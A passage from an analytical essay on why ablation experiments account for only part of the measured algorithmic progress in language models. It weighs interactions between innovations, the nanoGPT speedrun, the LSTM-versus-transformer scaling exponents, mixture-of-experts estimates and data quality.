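FlashAttention gives a rough idea of the noise in these figures. It speeds up attention by moving data around the chip more efficiently, which cut the smaller model's training time from 106 minutes to 83. It is not supposed to change what the model learns at each step, so its gain in operations should be a factor of exactly 1, or no improvement. The reported factor of 1.06 comes from a difference of only 0.005 in the lowest loss.

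The last two innovations in the table reduce the resources attention uses. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored information between the parallel units that carry out attention, and sparse attention lets each position draw on only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that both hurt the smaller model and had little effect on the larger one. But the larger model's reported losses conflict with that conclusion. Both variants reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.535 and 3.418, against 3.542), so under the paper's own rule each should have a gain of at least 1.

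The three helpful innovations together gave a gain of about 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one, although the researchers classify all three as equally helpful at any scale. Two model sizes and unfinished training runs aren't enough to establish that the gain declines with scale. Still, only the higher figure has received attention. Henry Josephson, one of the researchers, quotes only the 3.5 in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, and gives the model's size as 165 million parameters. He also notes that the experiments kept the training data fixed and measured loss, not performance on practical tasks.

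The two studies overlap most clearly on rotary encoding, for which Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 1.44, between the two values in the table. They compare it with a figure of 1.7 from Sanderson and colleagues, but that figure comes from a separate calculation based on published results. BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, performed about as well as a rotary model with 65 million after the same number of training steps, and 1.7 is the ratio of their parameter counts.

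The nanoGPT experiments did not include an LSTM, so their combined gain isn't comparable with the 7.9. For the transformer, Sanderson and colleagues relied on translation results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The basic transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and did at least as well as an older system that used 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of more than 20 times. A larger transformer roughly matched a group of older models that used about 50 times as much compute. Translation is a different task, but both gains are well above 7.9. Even the basic transformer used about 2,000 times as much compute as Gundlach and colleagues' baseline.

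## The view that the sum leaves things out: interactions and untested innovations

The simplest explanation for the low total is that it leaves things out. Innovations might strengthen one another in ways that tests of single components miss, or the list of innovations might be too short. Correcting for interactions lowers the total, so untested innovations are a better candidate. The main public evidence on how much they contribute comes from a competition to train a small model as fast as possible.

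### Reverting four components at once

Gundlach and colleagues trained a "Retro Transformer", a copy of their modern design with four components reverted together. They replaced the SwiGLU activation function with GeLU, rotary position encoding with sine waves, and the cosine learning-rate schedule with an inverse square root. They also went back to LayerNorm for normalisation, placing it after each step instead of before. The modern design needed only 1.33 times less compute than the Retro Transformer, whereas it would have needed 3.55 times less if the separate gains multiplied.

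The researchers made the same comparison for the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. Almost all of this discrepancy comes from the same four components, so it is not independent evidence of interaction. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 leaves about 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves about 5.9, so the two calculations nearly agree on that step.

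The size of this interaction is uncertain. The 1.33, like the 7.9, comes from fitted curves. Individual training runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33, and 5.9 instead of 7.9. The 2.7 is probably the fairer figure to compare with 3.55, because the researchers had no fitted curves for the four separate gains. Multiplying those gains then overstates the combined gain by a factor of 1.3, which implies a mild interaction. If the combined gain is 1.33, the overstatement is a factor of 2.7, which implies a strong one.

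Gundlach and colleagues explain the effect with an analogy. Putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car would probably produce a worse car than the original Model T, because the old engine doesn't suit the new parts. This test would therefore exaggerate the importance of modern engines, and repeating it for each of the other parts and multiplying the results would exaggerate the overall improvement in cars.

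Optimisers show the same dependence. AdamW gave the small transformer a 1.67-fold gain over SGD, yet most of the best LSTMs used SGD or RMSProp. Gundlach and colleagues trained both the LSTM and the transformer with AdamW, so the measured 7.9 leaves out any gain from the optimiser. Multiplying by 1.67 would raise the ablation total from 75.8 to about 127. But that would be right only if the LSTM also did much worse with SGD than with AdamW, and its developers' preference for SGD makes that doubtful.

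### Why removal and addition disagree

Suppose a recipe's efficiency is the amount of progress it makes per unit of compute, with the old recipe set at 1. Two innovations, A and B, have these effects:

| Recipe | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Old recipe | 1.0 |
| Old recipe with A | 0.9 |
| Old recipe with B | 1.1 |
| Old recipe with both | 2.0 |

An experimenter who starts with the full recipe and removes A sees efficiency fall from 2.0 to 1.1, so A appears to be worth 2.0 / 1.1 = 1.82. Removing only B leaves 0.9, so B appears to be worth 2.22. The product is about 4, twice the true gain. An experimenter who starts with the old recipe and adds one innovation at a time measures factors of 0.9 for A and 1.1 for B. Their product is 0.99, half the true gain, and the experimenter might discard A as harmful.

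Removal overstates the total here because each innovation depends on the other. If the two largely duplicated each other, removal would understate the total and adding each one separately would overstate it. For example, if each alone doubles efficiency and both together raise it only by a factor of 2.2, removing either one lowers efficiency by a factor of 1.1. Multiplying the two removal effects gives 1.21, while multiplying the two separate gains gives 4.

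Adding the innovations in sequence, and measuring each one on top of those before it, gives the right total in either case. In the table, adding A first gives 0.9 and then adding B gives 2.22, which multiply to the correct total of 2.0. The share of credit each innovation gets still depends on the order.

Sanderson and colleagues tested components by adding them separately and together, so their results can be used to check whether the gains depend on one another. In the smaller of their two models, the separate gains from LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention multiply to 3.65, and the combined gain was 3.48. In the larger model, the product was 1.92 and the combined gain was 1.80. If these components depended heavily on one another, the product should have been smaller than the combined gain, but it was slightly larger. Strong dependence among components therefore isn't a general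 rule, which is another reason to treat the gap between 3.55 and 1.33 with caution.

Interactions still can't account for the missing progress, and at the tested scale, correcting for them widens the gap. The factor of 7.9 comes from comparing two complete models, so it already includes any interactions among the tested components. If Gundlach and colleagues had multiplied the separate gains instead, their total would have been 21.7 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 208, and the headline estimate would have exceeded it by a factor of about 106. With the measured combination, that factor is 290. The borrowed factors for mixture of experts, training text and tokenisers haven't been corrected for interactions, and better text may also interact with better recipes.

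### Compute multipliers inside the labs

Counting more innovations could close the gap even if the innovations don't interact. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 passage in which Dario Amodei describes such a list from inside the industry. Amodei calls an innovation a compute multiplier if it lets a developer reach the same result for less money. With a multiplier of 2, a score of 40 per cent on a coding task might cost $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds many of these, often small (about 1.2×), sometimes medium-sized (about 2×) and very occasionally large (about 10×).

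Gains of this size could fill the gap if there were enough of them. A factor of 290 is equivalent to about 31 independent gains of 1.2×, or just over eight of 2×. Developers would have to find three or four of the smaller gains a year to reach 31 in nine years. But if small gains shrank in combination as much as the Retro Transformer's four components did, developers would need about 40 of them if the components' combined gain is 2.7×, or about 140 if it is 1.33×.

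A company's secret methods affect the headline estimate only if the company published test scores for models that used them. Most researchers behind the papers in Ho and colleagues' sample had no access to those methods.

Amodei's figure of about 4× a year is a guess about the current rate. He contrasts it with 1.68× a year from a paper his team published in 2020. That paper is apparently Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, whose 44-fold gain over seven years works out to nearly the same rate. He adds that the older figure leaves out hardware and efficiency, which suggests that the newer one includes them. At 1.68× a year, the total gain over the nine years behind the headline estimate would have been about 107-fold, not far above the 75.8-fold gain from the ablations.

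Byrnes doubts the higher rate. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training text. He allows 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the other components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for methods they did not test, which multiply to at most 9×. A tenfold gain over eight years is about 30 per cent a year.

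His main objection to Amodei's figure is double-counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60 per cent of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40 per cent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and restore utilisation to 60 per cent. The company may record this as a compute multiplier of 1.5. But estimates of the growth in its training compute already count the new chips as working at 60 per cent, so multiplying by 1.5 counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes sees the same problem when engineers adapt a model to the lower-precision arithmetic of a new chip, because the gain also appears as cheaper hardware.

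Published figures support him on utilisation. A commenter on his essay lists 30 per cent for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 per cent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 55 per cent for a system called MegaScale in 2024 and 39 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. The highest is less than twice the lowest, and the figures don't rise steadily. Utilisation doesn't affect a measure that counts operations, so these engineering gains could explain part of Amodei's 4× a year but none of the 22,000.

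Byrnes's estimate is weak support for a low total. He says he has no experience training language models, and he takes several of his factors from Gundlach and colleagues, so his result isn't independent of the ablations. Amodei has seen far more of the evidence, but he gives no list that anyone could check. Byrnes interprets him as implying at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years. Commenters objected that Amodei was describing only the current rate, and Amodei's lower figure for 2020 supports them.

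### What the tested list omits

The same commenter estimates that the field has produced more than 40 innovations, compared with six in the ablations, and lists 15 untested ones from recent Chinese models. These include training a model to predict several tokens at once, new ways of distributing tokens among the experts in a mixture, and Muon, an optimiser to which the commenter attributes a gain of about 2×. One of the researchers behind the ablations replied that both their study and Ho and colleagues' cover 2012 to mid-2023, so later innovations may be important but can't explain the progress made in that period.

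The omissions that matter are therefore older innovations. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the innovations that produced the LSTM, though they cite earlier work that found little benefit from most variations on it. Their LSTM's design dates from 2012 or earlier, but its training settings are mostly those of 2017, so the total leaves out whatever developers learned about training LSTMs in between.

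Some know-how may never have appeared in a paper. The commenter compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach a given score as two openly documented families from 2023, even though its developers split compute between parameters and text in an older, less efficient way. No method in the Gopher paper obviously accounts for the difference. Byrnes accepts that unpublished methods or better tuning could be responsible, but notes that Gopher's training collection held about 20 times as much book text. The tenfold advantage is too large to ignore, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the training methods from that of the data.

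### The nanoGPT speedrun

Better evidence on long lists of small improvements comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in May 2024. Contestants train a model on FineWeb until its loss falls to 3.28, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. The initial run, a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), took 45 minutes. Each record comes with its code, and contestants build on the previous record. Because they test each innovation on top of the earlier ones, multiplying the gains gives the overall speed-up, even if the innovations interact.

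| Stage | Record time | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13 |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31 |
| Before the October 2026 record | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403 |

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by where the idea came from. Contestants gained a factor of 6.7 by importing existing techniques, 3.0 by adapting existing work and 1.6 by inventing something new. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, used a new invention. So although the 31-fold speed-up took less than two years, much of it repeated progress already made elsewhere.

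The record times also mix savings in compute with faster execution of the same operations. Hans Gundlach, who led the ablation study, tried to separate the two in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026). He had AI models estimate the training tokens and FLOP behind each record, and concluded that nearly all of the roughly 30-fold gain came from using fewer operations and that faster execution contributed a factor of about 1.1.

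That factor looks too low. Byrnes mentions a 9 per cent speed-up in 2024 from installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. Two later upgrades cut the time by another 2.4 and 1.1 per cent, according to the list of records in Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026). Together the three upgrades amount to a factor of about 1.13, before counting any other engineering. For one stretch of the competition, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes savings of roughly 19 seconds to machine-learning changes and 9 seconds to engineering. But even if faster execution had contributed a factor of 1.5 overall, a 20-fold saving in compute would remain.

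On a separate track of the competition, contestants may change only the optimiser, its schedules, the model's starting values and a few other settings. The score is the number of training steps, so faster software doesn't help. The company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on this track for two weeks. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that they made about 10,000 runs and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. In the company's later comparison of 18 AI models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best reached 2,726 steps. The percentages in that comparison imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, a gain of less than 1.3×. Savings from the optimiser alone are therefore small compared with the gains on the main track, where contestants can change the whole design.

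The latest record shows that the headline time is now a poor guide to algorithmic progress. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of short token sequences and the tokens that usually follow them in a collection of 37 billion tokens. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On a set of passages that appear only one to five times in that collection, the record model has a loss of 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. The change cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger proportional gain than all the other records since January 2025 combined. But much of the improvement comes from looking up text that the model never trained on, and a count of the model's training operations excludes the work of building the table.

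### Why the speedrun found more than the ablations

The speedrun started with a transformer, so its 30-fold gain up to March 2026 should be compared with the modern transformer's gain over the Retro Transformer, which was 1.33-fold or 2.7-fold. The 7.9-fold gain also includes the replacement of the LSTM. Several causes contribute to the large difference between the speedrun's gain and the modern transformer's.

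The speedrun contestants tried far more changes than the four that Gundlach and colleagues reverted, and some of the most useful ones, such as Muon, date from after 2023. They also tuned everything for one model size, one dataset and one target loss. Gundlach suspects that part of the gain comes from tricks that work only at a particular scale, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the innovations probably won't work in larger models. Model size itself explains less, since gains were similar in the competition's 350-million-parameter track and in a test with 1.5 billion parameters, and only slightly larger in the smallest model.

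Gundlach also compared the speedrun with his own earlier results. He spread the 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2's release in 2019, at about 1.6× a year, and calculated a gain of 6.77× for 2019 to 2023. The ablation study predicts 2.85× for the same years. He thinks the study probably missed some innovations, though he also blames over-tuning and chance. If missed innovations explain the whole difference, they account for a factor of 2.4, which would reduce the shortfall from 290 to about 120. But he got the 6.77 by assuming a constant yearly rate, not by checking which of the winning ideas existed by 2023.

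A generous calculation replaces the 1.33 with the speedrun's full factor of 30, keeps the factor of 5.9 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and multiplies by the three borrowed factors. The product is about 1,700, still a factor of 13 short of 22,000. The true contribution of untested innovations at small scale should be lower, because this calculation counts later inventions and tricks that suit a single benchmark as progress made before 2023. Untested innovations could account for a substantial part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

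The cost of reproducing GPT-2 provides a looser check. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who can now match the largest GPT-2 model on a set of 22 tests for about $73. OpenAI paid about $43,000 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Many of the latest improvements to Karpathy's code came from the speedrun. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction could consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from faster execution and 8× from better training text. He chose these numbers to show that his account is possible, and other splits fit equally well. If the speedrun's 30-fold saving carried over in full and replaced the 5× for learning algorithms, only a factor of 1.3 would remain for the text.

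### Innovations that make larger runs possible

Some innovations matter because, without them, a large run would fail or would not fit on the available chips. Gundlach and colleagues mention that RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules barely reduced the compute their small models needed, but make training much more reliable. SGD in large batches nearly failed outright. When an old method can't reach the target at all, the compute-equivalent gain from replacing it has no finite value. In a tiny model that trains successfully with either method, the gain may be close to 1.

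Long passages pose a similar problem. Attention has to keep information about every earlier token in memory, and Byrnes explains that beyond a certain length the memory demands of the original transformer would leave the chips almost idle. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, made longer passages practical by storing much less. It lost some quality, most of which later designs recovered. Sanderson and colleagues' tests gave multi-query attention a gain of 0.67 in their smaller model, which makes it look like a step backwards, because their measure included the loss of quality but not the memory saved. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so their experiments could not have detected such a benefit either.

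These innovations explain less of the gap than their importance suggests, because the headline estimate mostly leaves them out too. When a more stable design lets a company train with ten times as much compute, Ho and colleagues' formula attributes the resulting improvement to compute. The formula counts an innovation as algorithmic progress only if it improves predictions at a given amount of compute.

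A model that sees more of an article before predicting its next word will usually predict better, and the rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the extra attention work on long passages. Some of the progress in Ho and colleagues' sample may therefore come from longer passages, since the ablations held passage length fixed. Byrnes considers this category very important but could not quantify it, and many of the best-known methods for extending passage length arrived too late for the 2012–2023 comparison.

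## The view that the gains grow with training compute

Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so experiments on tiny models capture only a fraction of the savings at the frontier. In their view, this explains most of the gap, rather than innovations missing from the experiments.

Steven Byrnes gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018's models, and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025's. Developers switch to the transformer in 2018 and then only build bigger models. A researcher who fits a trend to the published results will find a further tenfold gain from algorithms over those seven years, or nearly 40 per cent a year, although nobody improved an algorithm after 2018. The data that Ho and colleagues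 used could contain gains of this kind, because compute grew while algorithms improved.

### Training models at many sizes

To test whether the transformer's advantage widens with training compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on C4: the modern transformer, the Retro Transformer (the early-style design with four components reverted), and the one-layer LSTM. The transformers came in 12 sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs in 16 sizes, from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. At six operations per parameter per token, the runs took roughly 6 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The final experiments used eight Nvidia V100 chips for three days.

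Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as in the ablations. For each family, the researchers plotted the loss curves of all the model sizes together and took the lower edge as the lowest loss the family could reach at each level of compute. Stopping a run too early could leave part of this edge missing, while running it too long doesn't change the edge, because by then a larger model has reached a lower loss with the same compute.

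Tuning matters more in a comparison across model sizes than in one at a single size, because settings that suited small LSTMs but not large ones would make the LSTM appear to scale badly. For each architecture, the researchers therefore tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short trials, estimated the best rate at each size, and fitted a power law relating that rate to model size.

The LSTM may still have been at a disadvantage. The passages were 128 tokens long, but training traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, a setting taken from the 2017 study of well-tuned LSTMs. The transformers could learn from connections across the whole passage. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every scale, and its loss fell more slowly as compute grew.

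The researchers then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from each frontier and fitted a power law to the remainder:

L − 1.9 = A / C^a

They used the same floor for all three families because it is a property of the text, not of the model. When they let the fitting procedure choose a floor between 1.3 and 2.2 for each family, it chose values close to 1.9 every time. The fits gave these results:

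| Design | Exponent a | Coefficient A | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | about 1,700 times |
| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | about 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | about 31,000 times |

The two transformers' lines are nearly parallel on the logarithmic plot, while the LSTM's is clearly flatter. This suggests that the four reverted components give roughly the same gain at every scale, at least within the range tested. Transformers trained with SGD also had almost the same slope as those trained with AdamW, though they were less stable.

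Other research supports the transformer's exponent better than the LSTM's. Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how LSTMs scale, but for transformers they cite a 2024 study by Porian and others that used the same tokeniser on slightly different text and found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106. Droppo and Elibol reported in 2021 that transformers scaled better than LSTMs on speech data. But a 2022 study of translation by Bansal and others found little difference between designs, including one that combined an LSTM with a transformer. It measured how loss fell with the amount of training data, not with compute, so the two results don't directly conflict.

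### From two exponents to a multiplier

The fitted lines make it possible to calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. Let C be the compute that the transformer uses and K the compute that the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. Both models have the same irreducible loss, so their reducible losses must be equal too:

A_L / K^(a_L) = A_T / C^(a_T)

The subscript L stands for the LSTM and T for the transformer. Solving for K gives

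K = (A_L / A_T)^(1/a_L) × C^(a_T/a_L)

and dividing both sides by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

K / C = (A_L / A_T)^(1/a_L) × C^(a_T/a_L − 1)

For the early-style transformer, the first factor is (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067), or about 7.7 × 10^−5, and the exponent of C is 0.089 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.328. At 10^16 FLOP, C^0.328 is about 180,000, so the gain is about 14. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023, C^0.328 is about 18 million, so the gain is about 1,400.

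| Compute used by the transformer (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6.5 | 6.5 × 10^15 |
| 10^16 | 14 | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| 10^18 | 62 | 6.2 × 10^19 |
| 10^20 | 280 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1,400 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 6 × 10^23 (Chinchilla's budget) | 4,900 | 3 × 10^27 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's gain over the LSTM. Frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate. At that rate, a developer who kept building bigger transformers of the same design would increase their gain over the LSTM by 58 to 70 per cent a year, but would show no algorithmic progress when measured against an earlier transformer of that design.

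The result also depends on which model's compute stays fixed. The table fixes a transformer's budget and gives the compute an LSTM would need to match the transformer. If the LSTM's budget is fixed instead, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the same two lines give a gain of only about 230. The table's larger figure is the right one to compare with the headline estimate, because effective compute is the newer model's actual compute multiplied by the gain. But it requires extending the LSTM's line from about 10^17 FLOP to 1.8 × 10^25, so a small error in the slope would change the figure greatly.

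Translation results provide a rough check at an intermediate scale. At the basic 2017 transformer's budget of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, the fitted lines predict a gain of about 90. Translation comparisons by Sanderson and colleagues and by Hernandez and Brown found gains of roughly 20 to 60. These are smaller than predicted, but they are well above the gain at 10^15 FLOP, as expected if the advantage grows with scale. Ho and colleagues' much lower estimate of 7 to 10 is little evidence against such growth, because it assumes the same exponents for both architectures.

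### Splitting compute between parameters and text

The other strongly scale-dependent innovation is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into a bigger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at nearly the same rate. By their formula, the older rule is almost optimal at around 10^19 FLOP, so correcting it saves almost no compute there. Above that scale, the older rule makes the model increasingly oversized for the amount of text. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, whereas the optimal split under the formula is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The older split leaves a reducible loss of 0.53, mostly because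 the model sees too little text, compared with 0.43 for the better split. The better split could reach 0.53 with 3.7 times less compute.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the formula rather than measuring it by training models. They also assumed that developers followed the older rule exactly, which they didn't always do. Google trained PaLM with 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For that budget, the older rule gives 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens. Correcting a model built that way would give a gain of about 26. For the PaLM that Google actually trained, the same formula gives only about 3.6, and Ho and colleagues' corrected estimate is 1.6.

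### Rebuilding the total

To estimate the whole gain at 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, using Kaplan and colleagues' split | 352 | 72 per cent |
| Better split between parameters and text | 3.7 | 16 per cent |
| Scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 12 per cent |
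| All together | about 3,360 | 100 per cent |

The 2.6 apparently comes from multiplying the factor of about 1.3 between the Retro Transformer and the modern one by 2 for mixture of experts. The scale-dependent innovations account for the other 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 352 is lower than the 1,400 calculated above because it describes a transformer trained with the older split. In the experiments, the early-style transformer already had a sensible balance between parameters and text. The researchers worsened its predicted performance to match the older rule, which reduced its advantage over the LSTM by a factor of 3.7, and then counted the 2022 correction as a separate gain of 3.7. These adjustments cancel out, so multiplying 352 by 3.7 gives about 1,300, which is the gain from the two fitted lines. It differs from 1,400 because the published exponents are rounded.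 The disagreement over PaLM therefore affects how much of the gain is attributed to the 2022 correction, but not the total.

This account's total of 3,360 falls short of the headline gain of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, it covers 81 per cent of that gain, compared with 43 per cent for the ablation total. The paper's first version reported a total of 6,930 and attributed 91 per cent of the gains to the two scale-dependent innovations. Commentators still quote both figures. Gundlach and colleagues kept the 6,930 in their conference abstract. The 91 per cent refers to a larger budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which MIT FutureTech describes as the 2025 frontier.

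The researchers suggest that the remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better training text, tokenisers, errors in the exponents or many small untested innovations. Their estimated gain of 3,360 leaves out the factors of 3 for text and 1.6 for tokenisers that they borrowed for the small-scale total. Including both would raise the gain to about 16,000, within a factor of 1.4 of the headline figure. This is the strongest form of their case, because it uses the same innovations that gave a gain of only 75.8 at small scale. Most of the difference comes from calculating the transformer's advantage at a larger compute budget.

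The total could be higher still if the two transformers' lines aren't quite parallel. The modern design has an exponent of 0.093 and the early-style one 0.089, a difference that Gundlach and colleagues consider negligible. But comparing the modern transformer's own line with the LSTM's gives a gain of about 3,600 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the factor of 2 for mixture of experts would bring the total to about 7,200. So a slope difference that is hard to notice in models of a few million parameters can double the estimate at 2023 budgets.

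The choice of budget matters even more. Chinchilla, trained in 2022, used about 46 times as much compute as the budget chosen to represent 2023. At Chinchilla's budget, the gain over the LSTM would be about 4,900, and multiplying by 2.6 gives a total of about 12,800. However, most models in Ho and colleagues' sample used far less compute than Chinchilla. At 10^20 FLOP, near the middle of their usual range on a logarithmic scale, the total is only about 740, which is 30 times too low. Later models in the sample tended to be larger, so 740 is probably too low for the end of the period. But much of the data behind the headline trend comes from models too small for a gain of 3,360.

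### Nine years or eleven

The periods also don't match. Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as the gain from 2012 to 2023 and compare it with their own total of 3,360 for those 11 years. They describe the headline rate as 2.83 times a year, or a halving of the compute needed every eight months. That rate compounds to about 93,000 over 11 years, so their total would fall short by a factor of 28 instead of 6.5.

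The smaller shortfall is still defensible. All the innovations behind the 3,360 appeared after 2014, and the LSTM is a reasonable reference algorithm for either starting date. If the comparison started in 2014, the researchers' total would stay the same, and 22,000 would be the right figure to compare it with. The factor of 28 uses a headline figure that covers two more years of progress, and none of the gains in the researchers' total come from those years.

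The implied rate also depends on the starting date. A 3,360-fold gain works out to 2.1 times a year over 11 years, or about 2.5 times a year over nine, with the compute needed halving roughly every nine months. The nine-year rate is only slightly slower than the headline estimate and well within its statistical uncertainty.

### Mixture of experts at larger scales

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a twofold gain at every scale. In the August 2026 essay for Forethought, Tillman argues that this understates both the size of the gain and its dependence on compute. He cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. Both figures appear in the papers he cites, and both papers report that the advantage grows with compute, but their estimates of its size differ.

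The lower estimate, a gain of just over 7, is Tian and colleagues' prediction for a mixture that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts for each token. It comes from a formula they fitted to training runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. For this design, the formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter. It gives a gain of about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP, 2.9 at 10^18 and only 1.4 at the ablations' scale of about 10^15, which is far below that of any of the runs.

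In their large test, a mixture finished within 0.01 in loss of a dense model that used more than seven times as much compute, which supports the prediction. The dense model learned faster at first, and the mixture caught up only after long training. But both models used the same trillion tokens, so the test did not compare each at its own best balance of parameters and text.

The higher estimate comes from Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*. They split experts into smaller ones and let each token use more of them. This allowed a closer match between tokens and experts without changing the number of active parameters. They ran more than 100 experiments on mixtures with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters. Their fitted formula gives a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. Even 10^20 FLOP appears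 to be slightly beyond their largest runs, because only a small fraction of each model's parameters was active for any token.

The large gain that Krajewski and colleagues report grows slowly, from 20 to 40 over five powers of ten in compute, so most of it is already present at 10^20 FLOP. Over the same range, the fitted lines for the transformer and the LSTM imply that the transformer's advantage would grow about 44-fold.

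At that budget, the two studies' estimates of the gain differ by a factor of more than four. Tian and colleagues point out that the earlier study used sparser mixtures, with one expert in 64 active instead of one in 32. But their formula gives a gain of only about 5.5 for a mixture that sparse, so sparsity explains little of the difference. They also note that they tuned the training settings for each budget, whereas the earlier study used the same settings throughout. If those settings suited the mixtures better than the dense models, the earlier study would have overstated the gain.

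Clark and others found in 2022 that the advantage of mixtures shrinks as models grow. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this result to the fixed training set of 130 billion tokens. Mixtures need more text than dense models to reach their best performance, so a fixed amount is too little for large ones. Both later studies let the amount of text grow with compute and found the opposite trend. A constant gain is also possible in theory. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) considers when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents.

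Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 raises the total from 3,360 to about 11,800, which is less than a factor of 2 short of the headline gain of 22,000. Replacing it with 20 raises the total to about 33,600, which is more than the headline gain.

Tillman's argument is more convincing for models built since 2023 than for the progress that Ho and colleagues measured. Both large estimates depend on dividing experts into many small ones. Krajewski and colleagues published their scaling law in February 2024, after the period covered by the headline estimate, so Gundlach and colleagues exclude these newer methods. The formula from Tian and colleagues suggests that the factor of 2 used by Gundlach and colleagues is reasonable for older designs. It gives a gain of only about 2.6 at 10^22 FLOP for experts as large as the layer they replace, though that size is outside the range tested.

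## The view that better data explains the gap

Ablation experiments hold the training text fixed, so they can't measure progress from better text. If that progress was large enough, it could explain the gap by itself. Without the borrowed factor of 3 for training text, Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total is about 25, so better text would have to supply a factor of about 870 to reach the headline gain of 22,000.

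### Millidge's argument

The best-known case for this explanation is Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually divide progress into the part due to compute growth and a remainder they call algorithmic progress. Millidge thinks this name is misleading because much of the remainder comes from data. He wants forecasters to track compute, algorithms and data separately.

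Millidge's main example compares two openly available models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025. They have practically the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. He argues that a developer with an endless supply of Llama 2's training text would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2's data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which developers generate for training.

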